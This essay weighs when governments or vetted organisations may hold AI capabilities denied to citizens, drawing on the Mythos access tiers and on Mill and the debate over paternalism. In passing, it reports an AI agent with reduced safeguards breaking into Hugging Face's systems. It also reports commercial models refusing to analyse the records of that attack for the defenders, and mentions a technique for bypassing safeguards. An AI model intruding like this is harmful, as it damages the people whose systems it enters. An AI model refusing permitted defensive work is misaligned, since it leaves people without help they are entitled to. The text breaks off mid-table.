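# When Is It Legitimate for Governments to Have Powerful AI That Citizens Are Denied?

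## What unequal access to AI is and what would make it legitimate

Differential access means giving some people or organizations an AI capability and withholding it from others. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software, rather than the model as a whole. Governments, banks and security firms tend to get capabilities that ordinary citizens are denied. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the reasons for it and partly on who had the right to decide.

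The American company Anthropic, for example, offers the same underlying model as two products, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, its November 2026 announcement of the current versions. Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and users need approval to access it.

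Anthropic lets every user of its general models review code, patch known issues and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code without approval. Analysing malware or checking that a flaw is exploitable may be blocked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets the rules for approved users, removes such blocks at three levels. Defense Access covers analysing malware and validating vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Specialized Access is for teams that test power grids, flight operating systems or the networks that move money between banks.

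Citizens can get some access to Mythos 5.2. An independent researcher with a paid account, a photo ID and a plausible description of their work can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The two higher tiers are open only to organisations, so a government red team can apply to use Mythos for writing exploits but a private person with the same skills cannot.

### The forms it takes

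Arrangements for unequal access to AI differ in what they withhold and who withholds it. In the starkest form, exclusive state use, a government has a model, or a version of one, that nobody outside its circle may have. Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for American national security customers who work in classified environments, is close to this. The developer and the government decide on such an arrangement together, since the developer must agree to build the model and the government to buy it. A government could also decide alone, by training its own model or by ordering a developer to stop supplying anyone else.

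Early access is unequal only for a time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a first version of its Mythos model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders of critical software (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). The US government was among those with access (South China Morning Post, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public*, 2026). A public version followed in less than three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). A period like this is called a defender-first window, in which selected defenders have the capability before the public does and use the time to repair flaws that attackers will soon be able to find.

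The developer set that window and chose who got access during it, though Anthropic planned to expand access later "in consultation with the US government". Developers can also make governments wait. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time the company left Britain's AI Security Institute out of pre-release testing. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary route for the government to see such models early.

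Vetted tiers last longer. They sort users by identity and occupation, and they create what we can call vetted institutions, which are non-state bodies, such as hospitals or security firms, that someone has checked and approved. Under the Mythos rules, Anthropic does the vetting, but it reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion".

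Approved users often receive a less restricted version of a model that the public also has, and developers make such versions in two ways. Anthropic surrounds the public version with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests, and removes some of them for approved users. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request the classifiers flagged, and the user was notified of the switch. Mythos 5 was the same model as Fable 5 with some of the classifiers off. OpenAI trains a variant that refuses less. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared three levels of access on a real, already published flaw in a popular web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit for the flaw and offered detection tools instead, while the same model wrote the exploit for a verified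 defender. The verified defender's version refused to run the exploit against a live target, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber did so. OpenAI added that it did not intend this variant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the approved user, at least in this case, gains permission rather than much more capability.

A company or an agency can also withhold only what a model has found. It may discover a weakness in an encryption method, for example, and tell nobody, or tell only the government. Whoever makes the discovery first decides whether to disclose it, and a government may then ask or order them to keep it secret. They can also publish it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely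 used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, which presumably made it easier to decide to publish. When a finding is kept secret, people seldom know there is anything to ask for, whereas those who cannot have Mythos at least know that it exists.

### From GPT-2 to trusted access

OpenAI set an early pattern in February 2019 when it announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable English prose, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Everyone then had access to the same model, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn it later because GPT-2 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its parameters and run it.

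In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative called "structured access". The developer keeps the model on machines it controls and lets people use it through an interface. The developer can then permit some uses and block others, watch for abuse, and change the rules as it learns. All the tiers and safeguards of 2026 depend on this arrangement, since nobody can impose tiers on a model file that users already have.

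Structured access is a means of control, and it leaves open who should get what. For cybersecurity, Shaun Ee and co-authors proposed an answer in May 2025 and coined the term "differential access" for it. The differential they had in mind was the gap between attackers and defenders, as Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, later explained, and the aim was to make that gap as wide as possible. The 2025 proposal gives developers three approaches, which shade into one another as the capability becomes more dangerous:

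- Promote access, for lower-risk capabilities. The developer spreads them widely, even by open release, and helps important defenders to take them up.
- Manage access, for the middle range. The developer checks who its customers are and controls what each of them can do.
- Deny by default, for capabilities that would give an attacker something like the powers of a hostile state. Only a few defenders get access, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring. At the extreme, only the developer and governments do.

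The choice of approach depends on the capability, how securely a given defender can handle the tool, and how much everyone else depends on that defender. Defenders should get some advantage even under the strictest approach. But in one illustration, a high-risk system under managed access, Ee and co-authors put small businesses and the general public among those whose access the developer would restrict, because they are neither mature nor critical enough. That may well be the best way to protect a country's networks, but citizens have no part in this decision about their access. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge that managed access also delays the benefits of new models, makes it hard for outsiders to verify what developers claim about them, and "draws a sharp line between the AI haves and have-nots". They think society should decide collectively which capabilities warrant it.

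OpenAI's version began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, with automated identity checks for individuals and more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. By April the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company said it did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as proof of identity, that could admit both large and small defenders.

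The argument is strong, but OpenAI has since moved some way from it. Its programme, now called Daybreak Trusted Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI reviews requests before granting access, and individuals can apply only for Blue. Blue keeps the standard safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a lone researcher who wants fewer refusals from that model has no tier to apply for, though OpenAI makes some exceptions. A specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval on top of Red. Over the same months, Anthropic moved in the opposite direction, from giving access to about 40 chosen organisations to running a programme that individuals can join. The two companies now have rather similar systems of graded access, and each company decides who gets in.

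### Justified and legitimate restrictions

A good reason for withholding something does not establish who has the right to withhold it. The political philosopher A. John Simmons made this distinction about states in his 1999 essay "Justification and Legitimacy". On his account, justifying a state means showing that having it is better than the alternatives, while showing that it is legitimate means showing that it has the right to impose duties on particular people and make them comply. Similarly, a well-run business may do its town a great deal of good without having the right to make any resident a customer.

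A restriction on AI is justified when there are good enough reasons for it, whoever imposes it. It is legitimate when a body with the right to impose it does so through a procedure that those affected can reasonably be asked to accept. This standard of legitimacy is weaker than that of Simmons, who required the actual consent of the governed and concluded that existing states mostly lack legitimacy. His standard would rule out tax laws as well as every government restriction on AI, so it would not help distinguish better restrictions from worse ones.

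A restriction on AI can be justified without being legitimate. Suppose an official with no legal power over AI phones a developer and, by hinting at lost contracts, persuades it to withhold a capability that would help someone build a dangerous virus. The official has an excellent reason, but no law authorised the call, nobody recorded it, and a vaccine researcher who loses a useful tool has no one to complain to. A restriction can also be legitimate but unjustified. Suppose a parliament, after open debate, forbids the public to use some capability and provides for appeals and an expiry date, although free models from abroad already offer the same thing. Everyone can see who made the decision and how to undo it, but the law burdens honest users without achieving anything.

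The failure of reasons in the second example is plausible. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report of a technique for getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic then ran the reported tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. The test deserves some caution because the government had restricted Anthropic's own products. If it is right, the technique gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that both models were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

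Legitimacy in this sense is also different from public approval. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses the word in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. People can believe this because officials have misled them, and they can refuse to believe it even when a decision was properly made. Still, Abiri's central observation that performing well does not confer authority applies to both senses. For example, social media companies gave far more people the means to speak, but the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech.

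Abiri argues that private firms whose rules have the effects of public rules face judgement by public standards, and that in-house appeals can improve how a firm uses its power without explaining why the firm should hold it. How far this argument applies probably depends on the alternatives. A researcher whom Anthropic turns down can try OpenAI, unless they need a capability that only Anthropic has. Anthropic's choice of its first 40 or so partners can resemble a shop declining a sale, which requires nobody's authority. That comparison fails entirely once a government helps to choose the customers, as it does for Specialized Access, because a public authority is then deciding which members of the public may have access.

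### One capability or the whole model

The more a restriction takes away, the stronger the reasons for it have to be. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, can write exploits, but it can also translate letters, tutor children and check contracts. The danger that justifies withholding the exploits doesn't apply to these other uses. Withholding the whole model deprives people of thousands of harmless uses to prevent a few harmful ones, and gives whoever keeps it an advantage in nearly every kind of work. Withholding only the dangerous capability avoids most of these losses and most of that advantage. OpenAI chose this narrower restriction in September 2026 for its Astra model, which had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*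 (2026) described a plan to release Astra broadly and limit its strongest cyber capabilities, at first, to trusted testers.

When Fable 5 launched, more than 95% of sessions never triggered its safeguards, and in those sessions it performed effectively as well as Mythos. In April, by contrast, people outside the chosen group could not use a Mythos-class model for any purpose.

The remaining sessions are not spread evenly across users, so an average can mislead. Fable 5 at first passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, so the safeguards would have affected a biochemist all day and a historian hardly at all. Anthropic admitted that they were broader than it wanted. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% but kept those on dual-use work, such as virology and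 toxicology, which is useful both for good purposes and for serious harm. For a toxicologist, then, even a restriction on a single capability may need a good deal of justification.

The narrower course also presupposes that a developer can separate the capability from the rest of the model. Anthropic held back all of Mythos Preview in April because, it said, it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to do this. By June it judged that it did. An open competition to break Fable's classifiers had produced no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board, in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Once the separation works, whoever keeps the whole model restricted needs a new reason for doing so, but the original reason returns if the separation fails.

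A developer can also give people a model's results without giving them control of the model. Since August 2026, business customers of Claude Security, a scanning service, have been able to have Mythos 5 search their own code and suggest repairs, but they can't instruct the model themselves. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly, and that a list of suggested patches is much harder to abuse. Where a service like this would meet people's needs, a government or company needs a stronger justification for withholding the results too than for withholding only control of the model.

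### The questions to ask

Anyone judging a particular restriction can consider its reasons and effects before its procedure, because due process cannot justify a restriction that serves no purpose.

1. What is the reason? Preventing harm to others is a different ground from paternalism, which limits people's choices for their own good without their consent, and both differ from protecting an advantage for the state or a company.
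2. Whom does it delay? Dangerous users may have a substitute, another route to the same capability such as a rival model, a stolen copy or an open-weight release. The restriction may then hold up only the law-abiding.
3. Are those left out protected? People who cannot use a defensive tool may still benefit if others use it on their behalf, but someone has to check that this happens.
4. Does it create unchecked power? The worry here is domination, being subject to a power that can interfere with you without effective check, even if it never does.
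5. Could it let a few rule without the many? Those who hold power have always needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and a sufficiently capable AI might reduce that need.
6. Is it authorised, open to challenge and limited in time? Someone must have had the right to impose it, those affected must be able to contest it before a person who can change it, and it must end unless someone renews it for good reason.

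## Identifying the reason for the restriction

Governments and companies usually give a reason for withholding an AI capability, and most of these reasons involve one of three aims: to stop users from harming other people, to protect users from themselves, or to preserve an advantage that the state has. The burden of proof differs among the three, and a simple way to tell them apart is to imagine that an ordinary citizen gets the capability and ask whether a stranger, the citizen, or only the government might end up worse off.

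| Reason | What the restricting body has to show |
|---|---|
| Preventing harm to others | The harm is serious, the capability makes it noticeably likelier, and no milder measure would do |
| Protecting users from themselves | Users cannot judge the risk even after a clear warning, and the harm they avoid is worth the choice they lose |
| Preserving the state's advantage | The advantage serves the public and not just officials, and public access would destroy it |

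### Preventing harm to others

The best-known rule about harm comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may force people to act or refrain from acting only to prevent harm to others. A person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant". Under Mill's rule, friends and officials may argue or plead with someone about to make a mistake, but they may not compel them.

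Mill held that only harm to others can justify interference, but he warned that such harm doesn't always justify it. Someone who wins a competitive examination, for example, harms the candidates who lose, and nobody should prevent that.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill applies the rule to the sale of poisons, which resemble a dual-use AI capability. He thought the state would be right to ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but a ban would also affect people who want it for innocent and useful purposes. On this view, the ban infringes the buyer's liberty rather than the seller's. By the same reasoning, citizens who cannot use a restricted AI model have a stronger complaint than the company that cannot sell it.

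Mill then compared milder measures. A label saying "poison" takes away no one's freedom, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that it is dangerous. Requiring a doctor's certificate every time goes too far, since it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. Mill preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity, and the buyer's stated purpose. A buyer without a prescription might also have to bring a witness. This would make poisoners easier to trace with little inconvenience to honest buyers.

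The identity checks that AI companies now run descend from this register, but the companies also refuse, whereas Mill's seller mostly records. AI companies can also see every request, while a shopkeeper never sees what the buyer does with the poison at home. This makes misuse easier to catch but the record far more intrusive than a shop's ledger.

A register works by making detection likely, so it does little to stop an attacker in a country that will not prosecute. It also does little against a harm as large as a pandemic, because punishment would come too late. In such cases a government has some reason to refuse people access in advance. Mill accepted acting in advance against someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime", but most people an AI restriction affects have given no sign of this.

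### Burdening the many to stop a few

Most limits on cyber and biological capabilities are meant to protect people other than the user, such as those whose computers could be attacked or anyone who could catch a disease, so they are not paternalistic. They raise a different problem, which is that a large, harmless majority loses these capabilities because a few people might misuse them.

The case for accepting this can be put as a sum. Let *n* be the number of honest users and *c* the average cost to each of losing the capability. Let *m* be the number of people who would misuse it, *H* the average harm each would do, and *e* the share of that harm that the restriction really prevents. The benefits then exceed the costs if

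*e* × *m* × *H* > *n* × *c*

Suppose there are a million honest users and ten dangerous ones, who would each do $20 million of damage, and the restriction prevents half the total damage. It saves $100 million, so it is worth having if it costs honest users less than $100 each on average. For a capability that could help to start a pandemic, *H* is so large that even a small chance of one misuser may outweigh a lot of inconvenience to honest users. That is probably not true of code that defaces websites. If the dangerous users can easily get the same capability elsewhere, *e* is close to zero and the restriction is not worth having, however terrible the harm.

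Another argument for restricting everyone is that nobody can identify the dangerous few beforehand with much confidence, so waiting for proof would often mean acting too late. The restriction also protects the honest majority. A student who cannot obtain a protocol for altering a virus could be killed if someone else used it, and might reasonably accept the rule for that reason.

However, the cost may fall very unevenly, as it did with Anthropic's early biology safeguards. An average cost of $100 per person could mean that most people lose nothing while a few have their research projects ruined.

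It also seems unfair to take a freedom from people who have done nothing wrong because of what strangers may do with it. Mill accepted a special legal restriction on a man already convicted of violence when drunk, but only if it was "personal to himself". He rejected limits on the number of beer-houses, which inconvenienced everyone because some people would drink too much. He also thought governments were far more likely to abuse the power to prevent crime than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. A chemistry textbook, for example, makes poisoning slightly easier. Much the same objection is central to disputes over gun laws.

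When a capability is new, estimates of its dangers and benefits are mostly guesses, and they may be skewed because officials have a motive to overestimate the danger. The public would blame an official for allowing access that led to an attack, but hardly anyone would notice a cure that was never found because access was restricted.

These objections are serious, but I do not think they rule out preventive restrictions, because some biological capabilities could cause enormous harm.

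A good restriction covers only the dangerous capability. The body imposing it should try warnings, record-keeping and vetting before refusing outright, and should give the honest people who lose most from the restriction a workable way to get access. For example, a limit on virology questions is much easier to defend if a university virologist can get past it within a week.

### Protecting users from themselves

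In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says you act paternalistically towards someone when you interfere with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because you believe it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their good. He admits that "only" may be too strong, since people often act for several reasons.

A paternalistic rule may restrain someone other than the person it protects. A ban on swimming without a lifeguard restrains and protects the same people. A ban on making cigarettes restrains manufacturers to protect smokers, but it is still paternalistic if informed smokers accept the risk. A law that prohibits AI companies from giving the public risky personal advice would be paternalistic in the same way, even though the companies would pay the fines.

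Paternalists also disagree about how much interference is justified. Soft paternalism, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg defended, permits interference when someone is not acting voluntarily or does not know the facts. If a man is about to cross a broken bridge and cannot understand our warning, we may hold him back until we learn whether he knows about the damage, but then the choice is his. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. A soft paternalist could make a user of an AI model read a warning or wait a day, but could not permanently deny an informed adult access for that adult's own good.

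Some philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of what it assumes about people. According to Jonathan Quong, the paternalist acts on a negative judgement of another adult's ability to look after their own interests, and so denies their status as a free and equal citizen. Seana Shiffrin similarly objects when someone thinks their judgement is better than another person's and so substitutes it on matters that are the other person's to control. Fox (2019), in *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, points out that Shiffrin's definition of paternalism does not require any concern for the other person's good.

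The 2025 proposal for differential access would restrict some small businesses' access to powerful AI tools partly because they are not mature enough to handle them. If the worry is that attackers would steal the tools, the restriction is not paternalistic on Dworkin's definition or Quong's. It might be paternalistic on Shiffrin's, because someone else has decided that the business is not competent to choose how to defend its own network.

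Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, doubts that a negative judgement alone makes an act wrong. The judgement may be true and well supported, and everyone makes mistakes about their own good. People have equal moral status even if they are not equally good at making decisions. Turner grants that paternalistic policies can lower people's social standing or conceal contempt among policymakers, but thinks a general law is less insulting than interference by a friend because it does not single anyone out. Differential access loses some of that advantage because it divides citizens into those who may and may not use a capability, sometimes after assessing them individually.

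According to Fox, paternalism is disrespectful in an ordinary way, not a specially insulting one, and genuine concern for the person makes it somewhat less blameworthy. A company that refuses to give medical advice because it fears lawsuits cannot use that excuse.

Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, goes much further and defends coercive paternalism, meaning laws that force people to do what is good for them. Conly starts from evidence in psychology and behavioural economics that people often reason badly, even about how to reach their own goals. Education does not fix this, since people still take up smoking. If a friend is about to drink antifreeze and refuses to believe the warning, we grab the glass. Conly would also intervene to stop people from smoking or taking on excessive debt, and sees no natural line between permissible and impermissible paternalism. A measure is acceptable if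 its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological harm of interference.

Even this argument gives little support to keeping AI for governments. Conly stresses that everyone shares these weaknesses, so they do not justify giving one group power over another. If a capability is bad for its users, the argument favours withholding it from ministers too. Restrictions based on expertise are the exception. Conly notes that we accept prescriptions because most people lack the knowledge to choose their own medicines, and a similar argument might support giving an AI capability to doctors or engineers, but not to people because of their rank.

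The philosopher Jessica Flanigan rejects prescription requirements as well. A patient with diabetes may refuse insulin against medical advice but cannot buy it against medical advice. Flanigan argues that the reasons for letting patients refuse treatment also support letting them obtain it: better health on the whole, patients' knowledge of their own lives, and respect for their autonomy. Pharmacists could explain the risks and then sell the drug. Flanigan makes an exception where self-medication would create drug-resistant "superbugs", because that would harm others.

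In *Reconciling informed consent with prescription drug requirements*, Eyal replies that the evidence against prescriptions came from three studies, all funded or otherwise helped by interested drug manufacturers. Eyal also thinks the choice should depend on the drug, since asthma inhalers may be suitable for open sale while opioids are not. Forcing a treatment into someone's body is also humiliating in a way that refusing to sell them a pill usually isn't. *The value of autonomy and the right to self-medication* (2012) argues against Flanigan that autonomy is the weakest of the three grounds for informed consent, not the strongest.

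Prescription rules can also end. Cato Unbound's *Often, Doctor Knows Best* (2017) denies any right to self-medicate, but describes how some allergy and acid reflux drugs became available without a prescription after years of use had shown them to be safe. Restrictions on an AI capability could be lifted in the same way if someone collects the evidence. If a body restricts a capability for users' own good but never checks how approved users fare, it cannot learn that it was wrong.

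### Preserving the state's advantage

Some of the state's advantages protect its citizens. If a navy released a model that finds hostile submarines, it would help the submarines' owners to hide them. Restricting such a model is a way of preventing harm to others, with the added difficulty that citizens may be unable to see the evidence.

Other restrictions give the government an advantage over its own citizens. A tax office may have a model that spots fraud, which works less well once fraudsters can test their returns against it. Honest taxpayers gain from keeping that model secret. A government may also have a model that predicts how voters will react to a speech, which mainly helps those in office stay there. We can ask whether citizens in general would have good reason to let the state keep such an advantage if they knew how it was being used.

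A government needs a better reason for the restriction than that everyone seeks an advantage and losers have no right to complain. Mill said something like this about private competitors, provided that nobody used force or fraud, but a government makes the rules of the contest and pays for its models with the money of the people it excludes.

### What the excluded can claim

A developer does not wrong people merely by failing to build something for them. Citizens have a stronger complaint when a government stops a willing developer from supplying them or uses their taxes to build a system. They can make at least four kinds of claim, which call for different remedies.

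One claim citizens have is to free inquiry and speech. Mill held that people must be free to exchange opinions and suggestions about anything they are free to do. A historian of chemical weapons who cannot ask a model about them has lost part of that freedom, and someone else's access is a poor substitute for asking her own questions. In American law, limits on prior restraint (stopping speech before it happens) may strengthen some of these claims.

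A claim to self-protection is easier to meet indirectly, by having someone else provide the protection. The owner of a small clinic wants its records safe and may not care who finds the flaws in its software. But if nobody else looks for them, the owner has a strong case for getting the tool.

Fair opportunity concerns people whose work depends on access. A two-person security firm may lose its customers to a larger rival that has approval. The firm needs criteria that a small applicant can meet, even if not everyone gets the capability. Mill observed that every increase in cost is a prohibition for those who cannot afford it, and an expensive vetting process would exclude small firms in the same way.

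Finally, citizens can claim a right to equal political influence. If ministers can use the system to test a thousand versions of a law overnight and the opposition and the press cannot, the government's critics will struggle to find the law's flaws in time. Giving everyone the system would meet this claim, but giving it only to opposition parties, parliamentary researchers and journalists might also be enough.

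Montana turned part of such a claim into law when its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government action that restricts people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes, and so infringes their rights to property and free expression, to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Computational resources include algorithms, cryptography and machine learning, and government actions include permits and tests, so the act could cover a state vetting scheme.

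This is a demanding test. *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, a James Madison Institute paper advocating such laws, interprets it as placing the burden of proof on the government. A restriction to prevent mass poisoning could probably pass, but one that gave ministers a political advantage almost certainly could not. Paternalistic restrictions are harder to judge because "protecting the public" might include protecting people from themselves, although the act's examples include fraud, deepfakes and nuisances from data centres. An earlier draft from the Montana Legislature limited the permitted interests to public health or safety, but the final version dropped those words.

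The act is also narrower than its name suggests. It binds only the state and its local governments, so it does not apply to the federal export controls of June 2026 or to Anthropic's access tiers, which are a private company's decisions about whom to serve. The act protects only lawful purposes, so a legislature could shrink the right by making a purpose unlawful.

### Three examples

Suppose a regulator lets clinicians use a model that recommends drug doses but forbids the developer to give patients the same advice. When an adult asks about their own medicine, the reason for the restriction is mainly paternalistic. It is an odd precaution because, unlike a warning label, it withholds facts people need for an informed choice. Many drugs already require a prescription, so for those the rule adds a second barrier.

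The best argument for the rule is that a clinician may notice a wrong dose that a patient would miss. Its strength depends on the drug and on how often the model makes mistakes. An error about a common painkiller may do little damage, while an error about insulin could kill. The regulator could permit advice on safer drugs, require a warning and a suggestion to consult a pharmacist, and revisit the remaining restrictions as evidence accumulates. If a user seems suicidal, even a soft paternalist would allow the model to withhold the dose, at least for a while. If a parent asks about a child's dose, a mistake could harm someone other than the user, so the regulator can appeal to the harm principle.

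Working exploit code is a clearer case. A person who misuses it breaks into other people's systems, so the reason to restrict it is to prevent harm to others. Defenders also have legitimate uses for it, such as proving that a flaw is urgent. An identity check and a record of use would resemble Mill's register and would deter attackers who have something to lose. A company may need to check applicants more thoroughly before granting access if attackers would have nothing to lose or if their exploits could shut down a hospital.

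Anthropic goes further by closing its exploit-writing tier to individuals. Perhaps organisations are easier to hold to account, or better at keeping the tool secure. If those are the reasons, an individual who can show equally good security and accountability should have a way to qualify. Otherwise the rule burdens that person without a matching gain in safety.

In the third example, a finance ministry has a system that predicts growth, inflation and tax receipts better than anything outside government. The ministry might say that publication would cause panic (harm to others), that the public would misunderstand the forecasts (paternalism), or that traders would exploit them before a sale of government bonds (the state's advantage). The claim about traders is plausible because taxpayers would bear the loss, but it supports keeping only certain forecasts secret, and only until the sale. Panic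 is also possible, though officials would need to explain why a forecast would cause more of it than the bad news itself would later.

Neither argument justifies the ministry keeping the whole system to itself permanently. Whoever has it can see which tax cut is affordable and which budget will fail, and could time an election accordingly. The ministry could publish most forecasts, delay the few that would move markets, and let the opposition and an independent budget office run their own questions through the system. If it refused to do any of these things, it would most likely be trying to keep a political advantage.

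### When the stated reason hides another

Officials often have more than one motive. Sládeček notes in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?* (2024) that many people with different reasons take part in passing a law, which makes a purely paternalistic law difficult or even impossible to detect. Similarly, a minister may sincerely fear cyberattacks and also like having a tool that journalists lack. The second motive is a problem only if the danger of attacks would not be enough on its own to justify the restriction.

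One way to test a government's stated reason is to work out what restriction it would lead to and compare that with the actual one. A government that feared only exploit code would restrict only exploit code, give access to people who could show that they would use it safely, and lift the restriction once it no longer prevented attacks. If the government also withholds translation and tutoring, gives its political allies access without checking their security, or keeps the rule long after the danger has passed, it probably has another reason.

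Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models passes this test fairly well, because the company stopped withholding the whole model once it judged its safeguards ready. If Anthropic had kept selling the whole model only to chosen partners, observers would have had good grounds to suspect that it valued exclusivity for other reasons.

Vague language is another sign. "Safety" can mean the user's safety, a stranger's or the government's, and an official can switch between these meanings when someone questions the restriction. It helps to ask the official to say in one sentence who would be hurt, by whom and how. Others can test the claim that "criminals could use this to shut down hospitals," but "the public is not ready for this" could express a prediction about crime, a low opinion of the public or a wish to avoid embarrassment.

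The source of the evidence matters too. Eyal objected to Flanigan's studies because companies with an interest in the answer had helped produce them. An intelligence agency that wants a capability to itself has a similar interest in describing it as dangerous. So does a developer, because calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound very good. Their claims may still be true, but having an outside body measure how much the capability helps an attacker can give a more reliable answer than guessing at their motives.

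## Working out whom a restriction delays

A criminal gang denied Mythos may download another model that writes exploits just as well. A small clinic that wants to test its own network may have no alternative, or only one that it cannot run or legally use. The restriction then weakens the clinic without weakening the gang.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, responded in July 2026 after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse records of the attack, apparently because their safeguards mistook the records for an attack. The response team instead analysed them on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The intruder was mainly an internal OpenAI research model running with reduced safeguards, so the commercial safeguards delayed only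 the defenders. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but Commey also models the general problem mathematically.

### Attackers and defenders

Commey's model divides the people a restriction might affect into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to pursue a substitute.
- Opportunistic adversaries have few resources and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Their numbers grow as access gets easier.
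- Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

Real attackers don't always fit clearly into one of these two groups. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders, and notes that some criminal groups include state hackers working a second job. Thrill seekers with ready-made tools are clearly opportunistic, but a ransomware gang could belong to either group. Lohn also observes that smaller organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people, although a successful attack on them may do a lot of damage.

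Developers often don't say which attackers they have in mind when they assess a model's risks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that they describe an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. Officials who want to restrict a capability could do the same, because "bad actors" might mean a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service, and a restriction that stops the teenager might barely hinder the intelligence service.

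### How long each group waits

In the model, a developer withholds a capability and each group looks for a substitute. A group's acquisition rate, λ, measures how quickly it finds one. A rate of 0.95 a year means an average wait of 1/0.95 years, or about 13 months.

The rate covers every route to the capability. A group might build its own model, steal a copy, train a model on a better model's answers, buy access through a middleman, or wait for a competitor's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. Suppose theft has a rate of 0.25 a year and foreign releases a rate of 0.70, for a total of 0.95. Preventing all theft would then lengthen the average wait only from 13 months to 17.

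Commey's baseline assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but adversaries would plausibly be faster. They may want the capability more, have more practice at getting round controls, and be willing to break the law.

The model's main result about waiting is that a restriction gives adversaries more access time than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster. Access time is discounted here, so that having a capability this year counts for more than having it in three years. Compared with having the capability from the start, a group under restriction keeps a share of its access time equal to

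λ / (λ + ρ)

where ρ is the discount rate. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries keep 73% of their access time and defenders 67%. A higher λ always produces a higher share, which is why the faster group comes out ahead. That is only true on average. At these rates defenders would still find a substitute before adversaries about 42% of the time.

### What release would add

A policymaker may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. By then some members of each group would have found a substitute anyway, and releasing the model adds something only for those who had not. If *q* is how useful the capability is to a group and *t* is the time in years, release adds

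*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

to that group's expected capability, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. The second factor is simply the chance that the group still has no substitute. Release here means publishing the model's weights so that anyone can use it at once.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute after one year | What release adds, as a share of full usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
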